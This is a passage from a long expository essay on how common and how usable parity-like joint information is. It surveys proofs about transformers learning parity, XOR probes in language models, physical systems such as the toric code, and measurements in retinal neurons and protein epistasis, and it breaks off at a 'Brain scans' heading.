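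Today's language models are transformers, whose attention layers combine information from different positions in a text by taking weighted averages. This suits majority votes better than parities. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) proves that the average sensitivity of any function a one-layer transformer computes grows at most slightly faster than √n, the rate for majority. Parity's average sensitivity is n, so a single layer of fixed size can't compute parity for strings of every length. Two layers can compute it. The paper also constructs a four-layer transformer that does so without the unrealistic assumptions that earlier constructions needed.

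A single attention layer can handle more bits if it has more "heads", each of which takes its own weighted average. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) proves that k heads can compute the parity of k bits but not of k + 1. More processing after the heads may reduce the number required, but Hsu proves a limit in *Lower bounds for one-layer transformers that compute parity* (2026). If a rational function (one polynomial divided by another) is applied to the heads' output, the number of heads times the function's degree must be at least n/4 to compute the parity of n bits.

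These theorems are about what a network can represent, and a network that can represent parity may still fail to learn it. Step-by-step reasoning makes learning much easier. Suppose the target is the parity of 64 bits out of 100. There are about 2 × 10²⁷ possible sets of 64 bits. But a tree of 63 XORs can compute the same parity, starting with 32 XORs of two input bits each, then 16 XORs of those results, and so on. At each step the learner only has to find the right pair among at most about 13,000. Kim and Suzuki prove that if the training data include the correct intermediate results, a simplified one-layer transformer that writes out the steps can learn the whole parity from a single gradient update.

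*Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (Lyu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) analyses reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own steps and receives rewards. The model learns all the steps at once if each correct step earns a reward, but a reward for the final answer alone gives it almost no information about which bits matter.

A model may also learn the basic step from another task. *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) starts with a one-layer transformer that has learned to check whether the first and last letters of a string match, which amounts to an XOR of two bits. Applying that model repeatedly to its own output solves parity without further training.

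A transformer trained with visible intermediate steps can learn to work without displaying them. In *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) begin training with all the intermediate results visible, then hide them one level of the tree at a time. For 64 relevant bits, this takes six stages and six layers. The trained network computes one level of the tree in each layer and gives the answer in a single pass. Like Kim and Suzuki's, their proof is for a simplified transformer suited to the task, though they also report supporting experiments.

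Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, find the same contrast when they derive an upper bound on an idealised learner's error on new examples. The bound grows exponentially with the length of the parity in a single pass, but only linearly with step-by-step reasoning. This is consistent with the other results, although an upper bound can't prove that learning in a single pass is hard.

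Transformers can compute parity without written steps, but some learn to rely on them. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to write out a running result, and these models solved parity at every input length tested. When He and colleagues erased the written steps before the final answer, accuracy fell to chance. They prove that such a fall is unavoidable for some tasks, such as multiplying a long sequence of elements from a particular 60-element group. Parity isn't one of those tasks, because a circuit of fixed depth can compute it if its components can count. Accuracy on parity therefore fell because these models had learned to compute it in the written steps. Other models, which wrote no steps but received denser feedback in training, mostly solved parity in a single pass.

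In most of these training schemes, the feedback on intermediate steps shows the learner which bits to combine, so whoever supplies it must already know the parity. This suggests that two agents might share a concept of parity because someone taught it to them, but gives little reason to expect two untaught agents to discover the same long parity.

### XORs inside language models

Short parities may be common inside trained networks even when nobody trained the networks to compute them. The evidence comes from linear probes, which multiply each of a network's internal activations by a fixed weight, add up the results and compare the total with a threshold. If a network stores two yes-or-no features, a and b, along two separate directions, a probe can detect a, b, or whether at least one of them is present. It can't detect their XOR, because no straight line separates the cases where exactly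 one is present from the other two. It can get at most three of the four combinations right, which is 75% accuracy if all four are equally common.

*What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, a 2024 post, reports experiments intended to refute the claim that language models make such XORs readable even when they have no obvious use for them. The experiments gave Meta's LLaMA-2-13B true and false statements about the locations of cities. Some statements contained the word "not", and each began with either "Alice:" or "Bob:". Whether a statement began with "Alice:" is unrelated to whether it contained "not", and the XOR of these two features has no natural meaning. Yet a probe could read it almost perfectly from the model's activations. Probes could do the same for other arbitrary pairs of features, including whether a text ended with "banana" and whether the word before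 that was "true".

When the test was repeated with the model's weights shuffled, probes could still detect "Alice" and "not", but the probe for their XOR no longer beat 75% accuracy. Training must therefore have contributed to the XOR probe's earlier success.

Commenters who tried to reproduce the finding got weaker results. One used a different model and combined the "Alice" feature with the sentiment of product reviews. Probes for the separate features exceeded 90% accuracy, but the XOR probe reached at most 75%. Another reported that in Pythia-70m, a much smaller model, a probe beat 75% only in the last layer and at one point in training. The effect is clearly real in LLaMA-2-13B, but the phrase "arbitrary features" in the title is probably too strong for models in general.

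Several explanations are compatible with the evidence:

- The XOR may be a side effect of interference. If the network uses some of the same attention heads for both features, it will write a slightly differently when b is present, and a probe can pick up the difference.
- The network may compute many combinations early on because it can't yet tell which ones will be useful later. On this view most of the XORs are waste, but the habit of computing them pays off.
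- The network may have useful features that happen to correlate with both a and b being present. The XOR equals a + b − 2ab, where ab is 1 only if both are present, so a probe that can estimate ab from such features can also read the XOR. The post's author gave this explanation the most weight, without much confidence.

None of the three requires the network to use the XOR for anything. A successful probe shows that the XOR is easy to extract, but doesn't establish that the model has a concept of it.

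If all XORs were as prominent as the features themselves, probes would generalise much worse than they do. Suppose someone trains a probe to detect a, using only texts where b is absent. In those texts, a and the XOR of a and b are identical, so the probe would rely on both equally. On texts where b is present, the XOR is the opposite of a, and the probe's accuracy would fall to 50%. In practice, many probes generalise at least partly to new kinds of text. The XORs must therefore usually be less prominent than the features, and in the post's own data the model's activations did vary less along the XOR's direction.

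One commenter expected the effect to fade as more features are combined. That would greatly reduce the number of combinations that show it, since a thousand features have about half a million pairwise XORs but 2^1,000 combinations of every size.

A short XOR also avoids most of the problems with long parities, because only two inputs have to be right and the network has both. It may even have many copies of each. When a commenter passed random strings of bits through networks with random weights, probes could read the XOR of two bits only if the input contained many copies of each bit.

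## Does physics make joint information rare?

Long parities are hard to use, but this would hardly matter if the world contained very few of them. The known laws of physics relate only a few quantities at a time, which seems to be a reason to expect few long parities, but the states those laws produce are much less limited in this way.

### Laws that combine few variables

A physical system's energy function, or Hamiltonian, gives the energy of every possible arrangement of its parts. In equilibrium at temperature T, measured in units of energy, an arrangement with energy E has a probability proportional to e^(−E/T). The energy function therefore determines the probability distribution.

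Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, observe that the energy functions in physics are usually polynomials of degree 2 to 4, so each term involves at most four variables. For 1,000 bits, an arbitrary energy function has 2^1,000 coefficients, while one of degree 4 has about 42 billion. Locality reduces the number much further, because each part interacts directly only with its neighbours, and symmetry also reduces it. In their example, a quadratic energy function for a microphone's recording of air pressure at n moments has (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 coefficients, but only 2n if just neighbouring moments interact, and three if the law is also the same at all times. The standard model of particle physics has degree 4 and only 32 parameters.

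Parity is at the other extreme. If we write each bit as +1 or −1, the parity of n bits is their product, so an energy function that directly favours even parity needs a term of degree n. No known law has a term that multiplies a thousand separate variables. But an XOR of three neighbouring bits needs only a term of degree 3, so low order and locality give us a reason to expect only long parities to be rare.

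The central limit theorem provides a second argument. Quantities that add up many small independent contributions are approximately Gaussian. The logarithm of a joint Gaussian density is quadratic, so if every pair of variables is independent, all of them are independent together, and nothing like the XOR system can occur.

Lin and colleagues attach two warnings to their proposed explanation of why neural networks of practical size can model real data. If we start with a simple energy function and ignore some of the variables, the distribution of the rest is usually complicated. The distribution is also usually complicated if we observe arbitrary functions of the variables instead of the variables themselves. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) similarly objects that low polynomial order is irrelevant to the functions we care about, which recognise things the size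 of dogs from inputs the size of pixels.

### Pairwise interactions with joint effects

Simple laws can also produce joint effects when we observe every variable. *Disentangling high-order mechanisms and high-order behaviours in complex systems* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes a system's mechanisms, the interactions in its governing law, from its behaviours, the statistical patterns that result. It gives an example of a three-part system whose mechanisms involve only pairs of parts but whose behaviour involves all three.

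The system has three spins, each pointing up (1) or down (0), and any two have less energy when they point in opposite directions. Three spins can't all be opposite, so at least one pair must agree. Near absolute zero, the system is equally likely to be in any of the six arrangements with exactly one agreeing pair, and it is never in 000 or 111.

We can calculate the O-information from these six arrangements:

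- Each spin is up half the time, so its entropy is 1 bit.
- Each pair takes the values 00, 01, 10 and 11 with probabilities 1/6, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/6. Its entropy is 1.918 bits, so the two spins share 0.082 bits.
- All three spins together have an entropy of log₂ 6, or 2.585 bits.
- The total correlation is 3 − 2.585 = 0.415 bits, while the three pairs share only 3 × 0.082 = 0.245 bits.
- Ω = 2.585 + 3 × (1 − 1.918) = −0.17 bits.

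Synergy therefore outweighs redundancy, even though the spins interact only in pairs. Rosas and colleagues add that pairwise statistics can't explain this behaviour. The three pairwise mutual informations do add up to too little, but the full probability tables for the pairs determine the full joint distribution. Any arrangement has either one agreeing pair or three. Since each pair agrees a third of the time, the average number of agreeing pairs is one, so the three spins never all agree. The pair tables then give each of the other six arrangements a probability of 1/6. The pair tables of an XOR system, by contrast, are identical to those of three independent coin flips.

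*Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems* gives the general rule that, in equilibrium, if the energy is a sum of pairwise terms, so is the logarithm of the probability. A system whose parts interact only in pairs therefore can't be an XOR system at any temperature above zero, as long as we observe all its parts. Out of equilibrium, the rule doesn't apply, and pairwise interactions can produce irreducible three-way dependence.

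It also fails if one part is hidden. Consider four bits with the energy function

E = (x + y − z − 2a)²

Multiplying this out gives only products of two variables. The energy is lowest when x + y = z + 2a, so a and z are the two binary digits of the sum x + y. The last digit, z, is the XOR of x and y, and the carry, a, is their AND. At low temperature, an observer who can't see the carry finds almost exactly an XOR system among the other three bits.

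We can also chain these groups by using the output z of each as an input to the next. Someone who sees only the n inputs and the final output then sees n + 1 bits with even parity, although every interaction is local and pairwise. Low-order laws therefore allow parities of any length. But at any temperature above zero, each link in the chain sometimes fails, and the correlation shrinks exponentially with length, as it does for an observer with noisy readings.

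Hidden variables are common in practice. The same review describes species that compete only by eating the same resources. If the resources adjust quickly and an ecologist leaves them out of the model, the remaining equations contain terms that involve three species at once. These terms weaken competition as the community gets denser, but they don't correspond to any process in which three animals meet.

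High-order mechanisms don't guarantee high-order behaviour either. If three spins with values +1 and −1 must add up to 1, exactly one of them is −1. Their product is then always −1, so a three-way energy term has no effect. *Synergistic signatures of group mechanisms in higher-order systems* (2024) reports that when group mechanisms do produce synergy, the amount depends in a complicated way on their strength relative to lower-order mechanisms, and that low-order measurements miss it. So we can't estimate how much joint information a system has from the order of its laws alone.

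### How chaos creates joint information

Chaotic motion moves information out of individual variables and into their combinations. Wentworth describes this himself in *Maybe Insensitive Functions are a Natural Ontology Generator?* An observer of a gas starts out knowing the leading digits of each molecule's position and velocity, but almost none of the later digits. Collisions mix the two. Eventually the observer knows a lot about the leading and later digits in combination, but very little about either on its own. Wentworth compares this to flipping two coins in secret and telling someone only that they matched, so that the person learns how the coins are related but nothing about how either one landed.

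Two matching coins are also copies of each other, however, so their common value is an exact natural latent. A longer example avoids this. Suppose we know that a bit a is 0 and know nothing about the bits b, c and so on. A reversible step replaces a with a ⊕ b. We now know only that a and b are equal, as with Wentworth's coins. A second step replaces the new a with a ⊕ c. Now a, b and c have even parity, and any two of them are independent. After 999 such steps, our one bit of knowledge is that 1,000 bits have even parity.

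The amount of such information can be enormous. Imagine that a litre of air fills one half of an isolated container, and the partition is then removed. After many collisions, each molecule could be anywhere in the container, so its entropy has risen by 1 bit. But the laws of motion are reversible, so the joint entropy of all the molecules hasn't changed. The total correlation has therefore risen by 1 bit per molecule, or about 2.5 × 10²² bits. Hardly any of this correlation can be found within a small group of molecules, which look independent.

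This complicates the standard example of a natural latent. The temperature of this gas doesn't strictly mediate between its molecules, because learning the temperature leaves nearly all those correlations in place. It mediates only under the simpler distribution used by someone who can't track the correlations. Wentworth defends the example by arguing that nobody can track them. Even a superintelligence would measure the starting conditions with limited precision, so it would soon do no better than a human physicist who knows the energy and assumes that everything else is random. This seems right, but Wentworth is arguing that observers can't use joint information, which presupposes that the information exists.

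Conserved quantities are the exception to the mixing, since a gas keeps its energy however chaotic it is. But conservation doesn't make a quantity redundant. A commenter on Wentworth's post imagines laws of physics that flip random coins, but always an even number at a time. These laws conserve the parity of the coins, yet that parity is no easier to estimate from a sample than any other.

### Quantum records

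Quantum mechanics allows a more precise comparison between copied and joint information. Blume-Kohout and Zurek's *Quantum Darwinism* starts from the fact that people rarely measure an object directly. Someone reading a page, for example, catches some of the light that bounced off it. When a coin lands, trillions of scattered photons record which side is up, and thousands of cameras could each catch a different small fraction of them and show the same side. The paper treats this kind of agreement among independent observers as what makes a fact objective.

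They measure it with partial information plots, which are sample-size curves for a quantum system and its environment. Suppose the system is a single qubit, the quantum version of a bit, and its environment is 16 other qubits. In one case, each environment qubit holds a perfect copy of the system's value. In the other, the 17 qubits are in a joint state chosen at random from all possible ones. The second column of figures comes from Don Page's formula for the average entropy of part of a random state, which Blume-Kohout and Zurek use.

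| Environment qubits read | Information from copies (bits) | Information from a random state (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | less than 0.0001 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.004 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 1.73 |
| 12 | 1 | 1.996 |
| 16 | 2 | 2 |

(The total is 2 bits because quantum systems can be correlated in two incompatible kinds of measurement at once.)

The copies show an early plateau, while the random state reveals almost nothing until the observer has read nearly half the environment. Blume-Kohout and Zurek note that random states are close to the best possible codes for protecting information against lost qubits.

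Nearly all possible states store information jointly, and redundancy is rare. If even a small fixed proportion of states stored information redundantly, the average information in a small sample of the environment would stay noticeably above zero, but it falls exponentially as the environment grows. Blume-Kohout and Zurek conclude that the universe isn't in a random state, which is unsurprising, since it isn't in equilibrium. They propose "branching" states, in which each piece of the environment interacts with the system but not with the other pieces. In these states, the number of separate records grows in proportion to the size of the environment.

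Their analysis depends on a fixed division into parts, as natural latents do. If observers could divide the environment however they liked, every state in which it is entangled with the system would count as redundant.

Riedel, Zurek and Zwolak (2012), in *The rise and fall of redundancy in decoherence and quantum Darwinism*, simulated how redundant information becomes joint information. One qubit interacted with 16 spins about 100 times as strongly as the spins interacted with one another. At first the environment held hardly any information about the qubit. By time 10 (in the simulation's units), a few spins were enough to reveal its value. The weaker interactions among the spins then began to matter, and by time 500 an observer needed about half the environment to learn the value. The environment still held the same amount of information, but it was now in correlations between the spins.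 Riedel and colleagues compare this to learning whether two playing cards have the same suit, which you can't tell from one card.

Every interaction in this model is between two spins, so low-order laws are not enough to preserve redundancy. Riedel and colleagues prove that redundancy is also lost in the limit of a large environment, and argue that any relaxation to equilibrium destroys it. How long redundant records last depends on what carries them. Photons barely interact with one another, so light that has bounced off a large molecule keeps many separate records of the molecule's position. An argon atom in dense nitrogen gas leaves no such records, because the nitrogen molecules keep colliding. The redundancy of everyday facts therefore depends heavily on light and on the world still being far from equilibrium.

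### The toric code

In random states and chaotic gases, joint information is a side effect that nobody can use. Topological order is a more serious counterexample to the idea that local laws favour local information. In a topologically ordered material, local interactions produce stable states that nobody can tell apart by measuring any one local region. The best-known natural examples are the fractional quantum Hall states, which physicists observe in thin layers of electrons at very low temperatures and in strong magnetic fields.

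The simplest model is Alexei Kitaev's toric code. Take a square grid with L rows and L columns, and join its opposite sides so that it forms a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Put a qubit on each of the grid's 2L² edges. There are two incompatible ways to measure a qubit, Z and X, and each gives 0 or 1. The energy function consists of parity checks:

- For each small square, the Z values on its four sides should have even parity.
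- For each corner, the X values on the four edges that meet there should have even parity.

Each violated check adds a fixed amount of energy. A square and a corner share either no edges or two, so all the checks are compatible and one state can satisfy them all. Each check involves only four neighbouring qubits, which is within the range of orders that Lin and colleagues consider typical of physics.

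Castelnovo and Chamon (2007) count the states of lowest energy in *Entanglement and topological entropy of the toric code at finite temperature*. There are L² checks of each type, but one of each type follows from the rest, since every edge belongs to two squares and joins two corners. This leaves 2L² − 2 independent constraints on 2L² qubits, so two qubits' worth of information remains free, which gives four states. Only operations that span the whole system can tell them apart, such as measuring Z on every edge of a row that runs all the way around the torus and taking the parity.

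This parity is redundant across rows, since each of the L rows reveals the same bit on its own. Consider the strip of squares between two neighbouring rows. If we add up the checks on these squares, each edge of the two rows counts once and each edge that crosses the strip counts twice. The two rows together therefore have even parity, so both rows have the same parity. The same argument applies to every pair of neighbouring rows around the torus.

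If we treat each row as a part and leave out the edges between rows, this bit is an exact natural latent for the Z values. Every row determines it, and once we know it, the rows are independent. If the parts are single qubits or small patches instead, no part contains any information about it. So the toric code is a counterexample to redundancy only for observers who see compact regions. Most observers do, but the definition of a natural latent doesn't require parts to be compact.

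### Topological order as secret sharing

Physicists detect topological order with a quantity that turns out to be a measure of synergy. Draw a ring-shaped region on the toric code and divide it into three arcs, A, B and C. The topological entanglement entropy of the ring is

γ = S(AB) + S(BC) + S(CA) − S(A) − S(B) − S(C) − S(ABC)

where S is the quantum version of entropy. For three variables, this is the O-information with its sign reversed.

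In the toric code, γ is 2 bits, which come from two XOR systems. Any closed loop of edges around the ring has even Z parity, because that parity is the sum of the checks on all the squares inside the loop, including those in the hole. The parities of the loop's three sections, one in each arc, therefore form one XOR system, and the X checks provide the other. Castelnovo and Chamon found that each type of check contributes half of the topological entropy, and that each half on its own is a classical effect.

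The ring also shows how local checks can leave a constraint on the whole ring when some variables are hidden. The checks in the hole involve qubits that an observer of the ring can't see.

*Information-theoretical analysis of topological entanglement entropy and multipartite correlations* (Kato, Furrer and Murao, 2015) proves that γ has two other meanings. First, it equals the part of the three regions' dependence that their pairs don't account for. This is the quantum version of a measure that James and Crutchfield used to separate their two distributions. The measure would be zero for the three frustrated spins, whose pair tables determine their joint distribution, but it is 2 bits for the ring. The toric code's synergy is therefore the stronger, XOR kind.

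Second, γ is the best possible rate for a secret sharing scheme. A dealer starts with many copies of the state and hides a message by altering them in ways that don't show up in any two of the three regions. Someone with all three can read γ bits per copy. In the toric code, the dealer can hide a bit by flipping a chain of qubits across one arc, from the hole to the outside. This makes the loop parity odd without violating any check that lies within the ring. The dealer starts with a state that local interactions produce, whereas the dealer in Shamir's scheme has to construct the shares from scratch.

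*Jones index, secret sharing and total quantum dimension* (2016) relates the capacity of such schemes to a property of the material, its total quantum dimension D. The schemes can hide D or D² different messages, depending on the shape of the regions. For the toric code, D is 2, which gives 1 bit for a disc cut into three sectors and 2 bits for the ring.

Kato and colleagues assume in their proofs that regions which don't touch are exactly independent, as they are in the toric code. In real materials, such regions are only nearly independent. Kato and colleagues also prove an approximate version of the first result that covers this case, for one way of arranging the regions.

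### What heat does to it

All of this applies at absolute zero. Above it, random errors violate some of the checks. *Long-Range Toric Code* (Gliozzi, Hughes and Kim, 2026) explains why the stored parity doesn't survive this in two dimensions. An error on one qubit violates the checks on either side of it, and more errors can move these two violations apart without adding energy. The number of places they could be grows with the size of the grid, so separating them raises the entropy by an amount proportional to ln L. The change in free energy is ΔE − TΔS, and on a large enough grid the second term is larger than the first at any temperature above zero, so the violations move freely. If one of them moves around the torus and reaches the other, every check holds again, but the stored parity may have flipped.

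Whether joint information survives on a finite grid depends on the grid's temperature and size. According to Castelnovo and Chamon, the expected number of violations is about L² × e^(−2λ/T), where λ is the strength of the checks. At a temperature of λ/10, this number reaches one when the grid is about 22,000 edges across, and at λ/20 when it is about 490 million across. *Topological Order and Quantum Criticality* (2009) states that the topological entropy keeps its full value if the temperature falls to zero at fixed size, but vanishes if the size goes to infinity first, however low the temperature. *Quantum memories at finite temperature* (2014) cites a theorem by Matthew Hastings that extends this result to every two-dimensional model with compatible local checks.

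Redundant storage in two dimensions is much sturdier. In the Ising model of an ordinary magnet, neighbouring spins have lower energy when they agree, and the majority direction stores one bit. The table compares the two kinds of storage at low but nonzero temperatures.

| System | Dimensions | What it can store |
|---|---|---|
| Magnet | 1 | nothing |
| Magnet | 2 | a classical bit, redundantly |
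| Toric code | 2 | nothing |
| Toric code | 3 | classical bits, jointly |
| Toric code | 4 | quantum information, jointly |

*Topological order, entanglement, and quantum memory at finite temperature* (2011) gives the results for the two-dimensional magnet and for the toric code in two and three dimensions. In three dimensions, some of the violations form closed loops instead of points. A longer loop takes more energy to form, so large loops are rare at low temperatures. In *Topological order in a three-dimensional toric code at finite temperature*, Castelnovo and Chamon (2008) calculate that half the topological entropy disappears at any temperature above zero, while the other half lasts until a critical temperature. Joint storage can therefore survive heat in three dimensions, though only classical information survives in this model.

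Zhou, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Finite-temperature quantum topological order in three dimensions*, changed the checks so that the point-like violations behave like fermions, the class of particles that includes electrons. They prove that below a certain temperature, no mixture of states with only short-range entanglement comes close to the state of this variant. Even so, the variant can store only classical information above absolute zero.

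Gliozzi and colleagues instead stay in two dimensions and add checks on square loops of every size, with strengths that fall as a power α of the loop's perimeter. If α is more than 1 and at most 2, separated violations keep attracting each other, and their calculations and simulations indicate that the stored information survives at low temperatures. If α is between 2 and 3, the protection works only up to a finite, though very large, distance. But a check on a square with sides of length R multiplies 4R qubits, so this model needs high-order, long-range terms that are missing from the known laws. The low-order argument is therefore strong here, because the lack of such terms makes joint information in two dimensions hard to protect from heat.

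Engineers can protect it by continually measuring all the checks. Violated checks mark the ends of each chain of errors, so engineers can usually repair the damage before a chain crosses the grid. Several groups have prepared the toric code on programmable quantum devices, which use constant intervention to provide protection that the material wouldn't provide by itself.

### The sense in which joint information is rare

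Physics doesn't make joint information rare in general. Nearly every possible quantum state of a large system contains a lot of it, and an ordinary gas gains a vast amount each time it expands. But joint information that spans many parts and that somebody can read is rare. To read it, an observer needs nearly all the relevant parts, almost no errors, and knowledge of which combination to compute, and anyone watching a gas lacks all three.

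The physical argument for redundancy therefore needs rewording. As information travels, noise and chaos scatter most of it into combinations that no realistic observer could reassemble, but they don't destroy it. The information that stays readable is mostly what exists in many copies or in sums of many small contributions. This may be all that matters for a theory about the concepts that observers form. But the rarity of joint information is then a fact about observers in a warm, noisy world, and doesn't follow from physical laws alone.

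It also allows exceptions. A parity of three or four nearby variables needs no unusual laws and can tolerate moderate noise. Longer parities can last wherever something keeps the error rate low, as engineers do in computer memory and as natural selection might have done in living cells. Researchers therefore have to measure how much joint information a brain or a protein contains.

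## How much joint information has been measured in brains, proteins and neural networks?

One of the best-known measurements comes from salamander eyes. In *Weak pairwise correlations imply strongly correlated network states in a neural population*, Schneidman, Berry and colleagues (2006) recorded 40 retinal ganglion cells, which carry signals from the eye to the brain, while showing the retina films of natural scenes. They divided about an hour of recording into 20-millisecond windows and wrote 1 for each cell that fired in a window and 0 for each that did not.

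Most pairs of cells were only weakly correlated, with nine in ten correlation coefficients between −0.02 and 0.1. Yet ten of the 40 cells fired in the same window several times a minute, which would have happened about once every three weeks if the cells were independent. Either there were specific dependences among many cells at once, or many weak pairwise dependences added up.

To find out which, Schneidman and colleagues fitted the most random distribution that matches each cell's firing rate and each pair's correlation. For ten cells, this model has 55 adjustable numbers, while a full table of firing patterns has 1,023. Across 250 groups of ten cells, the pairs accounted for about 90% of the total correlation. Telling the model from the real data would typically take thousands of windows. The percentage was similar for guinea pig retinas and cortical neurons grown in a dish.

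### When pairs are enough

A pairwise model's good fit to ten cells may reveal little about a whole retina. Roudi and Nirenberg (2008), in *Pairwise maximum entropy models for studying large biological systems*, argue that results from groups below a crossover size have no predictive power for large systems. The salamander data show why. The cells fired between 0.3 and 4.5 times a second, so even ten of the fastest would produce only 0.9 spikes per window on average. When most windows contain one spike or none, patterns that involve three or more cells are too rare to affect the statistics much. Merchan and Nemenman (2015) note in *On the sufficiency of pairwise interactions in maximum entropy models of biological networks* that pairwise models proved insufficient for later recordings of larger groups.

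Merchan and Nemenman asked why pairwise models had worked so often, including for natural images and the velocities of birds in flocks. They show that a dense network of XORs can look pairwise. Let X₃ be the XOR of X₁ and X₂, and add a fourth bit, X₄ = X₂ ⊕ X₃, which is always a copy of X₁. A fifth bit, X₅ = X₂ ⊕ X₄, is a copy of X₃. Two of the three XOR rules therefore reduce to equalities between two bits, which a pairwise model captures exactly. The copies are unavoidable because the system contains only two free coin flips. XORs can make only three varying bits from them, the two flips and their XOR, so any further bit has to repeat one of these or be constant.

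They then simulated random networks of up to 22 units, in which every interaction involved three or four units. The pairwise model almost never missed more than 0.3 bits per unit, which they consider quite good, but that can be a large share of the dependence between units. In the four-way networks, each unit alone is equally likely to be in either of its two states, so the total correlation per unit is 1 bit minus the entropy per unit. When the entropy was about 0.25 bits per unit, the pairwise model missed 0.04 of 0.75 bits, or about 5%. When it was between 0.5 and 0.6 bits, the model missed 0.25 to 0.3 bits out of 0.4 to 0.5, which is half or more.

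So pairwise models do well when a network has so many strong constraints that only a few states remain likely, and poorly when the constraints are looser. Merchan and Nemenman leave open whether this explains the biological results. If it does, the retina could have many high-order mechanisms and still show mostly redundant behaviour.

### Mutations in proteins

Proteins allow a more controlled test, because biologists can build the combinations they want to study. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a mutation changes the amino acid at one site in the chain. Epistasis means that the effect of one mutation depends on which others are present. To measure it, biologists make a library of variants with many or all combinations of amino acids at a few chosen sites, then test how well each variant works, for instance how tightly it binds to another molecule. The sites vary independently in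 such a library, so epistasis here is synergy about a target (the protein's function), not dependence among the sites.

One way to separate the orders of epistasis starts from the average function of all variants. The first-order effect of an amino acid is the average function of the variants that contain it, minus the overall average. The second-order effect of two amino acids is the average function of the variants that contain both, minus the overall average and the two first-order effects. Higher orders are defined in the same way, and each explains its own share of the variance. The table gives these shares for some simple rules about three mutations, assuming all eight combinations are equally common.

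| The protein works if | First order | Second order | Third order |
|---|---|---|---|
| one particular mutation is present | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| at least two of the three are present | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| all three are present | 43% | 43% | 14% |
| an odd number are present | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Parity is the only one of these rules for which lower-order terms explain none of the variance. When all three mutations are necessary, the first- and second-order terms together still explain 86% of the variance.

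Park, Metzger and Thornton (2024), in *The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships*, applied this method to 20 existing datasets on antibodies, enzymes, fluorescent proteins and others. The libraries had 3 to 16 variable sites and up to 160,000 possible variants. They also allowed for an S-shaped curve between a variant's total score and its measured function, because every experiment has a minimum and maximum value it can measure. Including the curve considerably changed the median variance explained.

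| Effects included | Without the curve | With the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Single sites | 59% | 92% |
| Single sites and pairs | 87% | 96% |
| Single sites, pairs and triples | 95% | 98% |

With pairs and the curve included, every dataset reached at least 92%. At most 2% of the variants in any dataset missed their predicted value by more than a fifth of the measured range, and these might be cases of strong high-order epistasis. In all but one dataset, between 6 and 44 effects were enough to predict function with 90% accuracy. The exception was a protein whose sites the experimenters had chosen because they were likely to interact.

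A sum of separate effects followed by an S-shaped curve is a soft version of a weighted vote, the type of function that best survives noise and missing inputs. If most proteins work like this, they support a theory based on redundancy. But the curve can also hide a joint requirement. A protein that binds its target only when several mutations are all present can be described as a vote with a very high threshold and no interaction. In one antibody dataset, 99.9% of the variants were at the measurement floor, and single-site effects explained 1% of the variance without the curve and 97% with it.

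### The dispute over high-order epistasis

Dupic, Phillips and Desai (2024), in *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple*, object to this use of the curve. Many of the 20 datasets record binding energies, which they argue should add up without any correction. Where most variants don't bind at all, they think it more likely that several mutations do nothing separately but produce binding together. Park and colleagues replied in *On the Analysis of Protein Genetic Architecture* (2024) that a limited measurement range affects energies too, and that fitting the curve and the interactions simultaneously does not underestimate the interactions under realistic conditions.

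The two groups also disagree about whether variance is the right measure. *Detecting High-Order Epistasis in Nonlinear Genotype-Phenotype Maps* (2017) corrected for nonlinearity and still found at least one statistically significant interaction among four or more mutations in every dataset it examined. Many high-order effects were as large as the pairwise ones. *Adaptation in protein fitness landscapes is facilitated by indirect paths* (2016) describes a case in which two mutations work better together than expected if a third site carries the amino acid isoleucine, but worse than expected if it carries tyrosine or tryptophan.

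Effects like these can be large yet explain little additional variance. Dupic and colleagues simulated a protein in which third-order effects had the same total size as the effects of each lower order, and found that including the third-order effects improved the fit only slightly. They defined the effects relative to one reference sequence rather than the average of all variants. That choice seems more relevant to evolution from a particular ancestor, since the mutations happen one at a time to an actual protein.

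How much of an effect counts as interaction depends heavily on the choice of reference. Suppose a protein works only if two mutations are both present. Relative to the unmutated sequence, neither mutation has an effect alone, so the whole effect is an interaction. If the reference is the average instead, two thirds of the variance is first-order.

Effects defined by a reference sequence are also more sensitive to noise. A fifth-order effect calculated directly from its definition combines 32 measurements, so its random error is nearly six times that of a single measurement. Park and colleagues simulated a protein with no fifth-order effects, added a little noise, and found that the standard fitting procedure produced fifth-order effects larger than any of the lower-order ones. But their simulated protein had only five sites, so there were no other sites over which to average a fifth-order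 effect. Dupic and colleagues analysed a 16-site antibody library, where a fit can average each fifth-order effect over 2,048 settings of the other 11 sites. They estimate an error of about 0.005 for effects that reach 0.5, and a test on held-out variants favoured a model with interactions up to the fifth order.

Both groups accept that high-order effects explain little additional variance in these datasets, so the claim that function is simple on average seems well supported for small libraries. Some high-order effects are probably still real, and a few could greatly affect which paths evolution can take.

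Newer data mostly agree on the average but differ in the details. *Epistasis facilitates functional evolution in an ancient transcription factor* (2024) attributes almost all the variation in a gene-regulating protein to single sites and pairs. *Biophysical trade-offs in antibody evolution are resolved by conformation-mediated epistasis* (2026) reports that interactions of all orders explained 22% of the variation in how tightly an antibody bound one coronavirus strain, and 9% and 10% for two others. In libraries that vary tens of sites at once, interactions among three or more sites account for between almost none and about 60% of the variance due to epistasis, but at most about 15% of the total variance.

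In RNA, interactions among sites can explain more of the variance than the sites do alone. *Inference and Visualization of Complex Genotype–Phenotype Maps* (2026) analysed a short sequence to which bacterial ribosomes attach before making a protein. Three of its sites each explained an average of 2.6% of the variance alone, while the three-way interactions involving each site explained 8.4%.

A statistical interaction among three amino acids does not establish that they physically act on one another. *Epistasis* (2026) points out that statistical interactions can occur between distant sites, or even between two enzymes in the same pathway, and that they are even harder to interpret physically when more than two mutations are involved.

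### Brain scans

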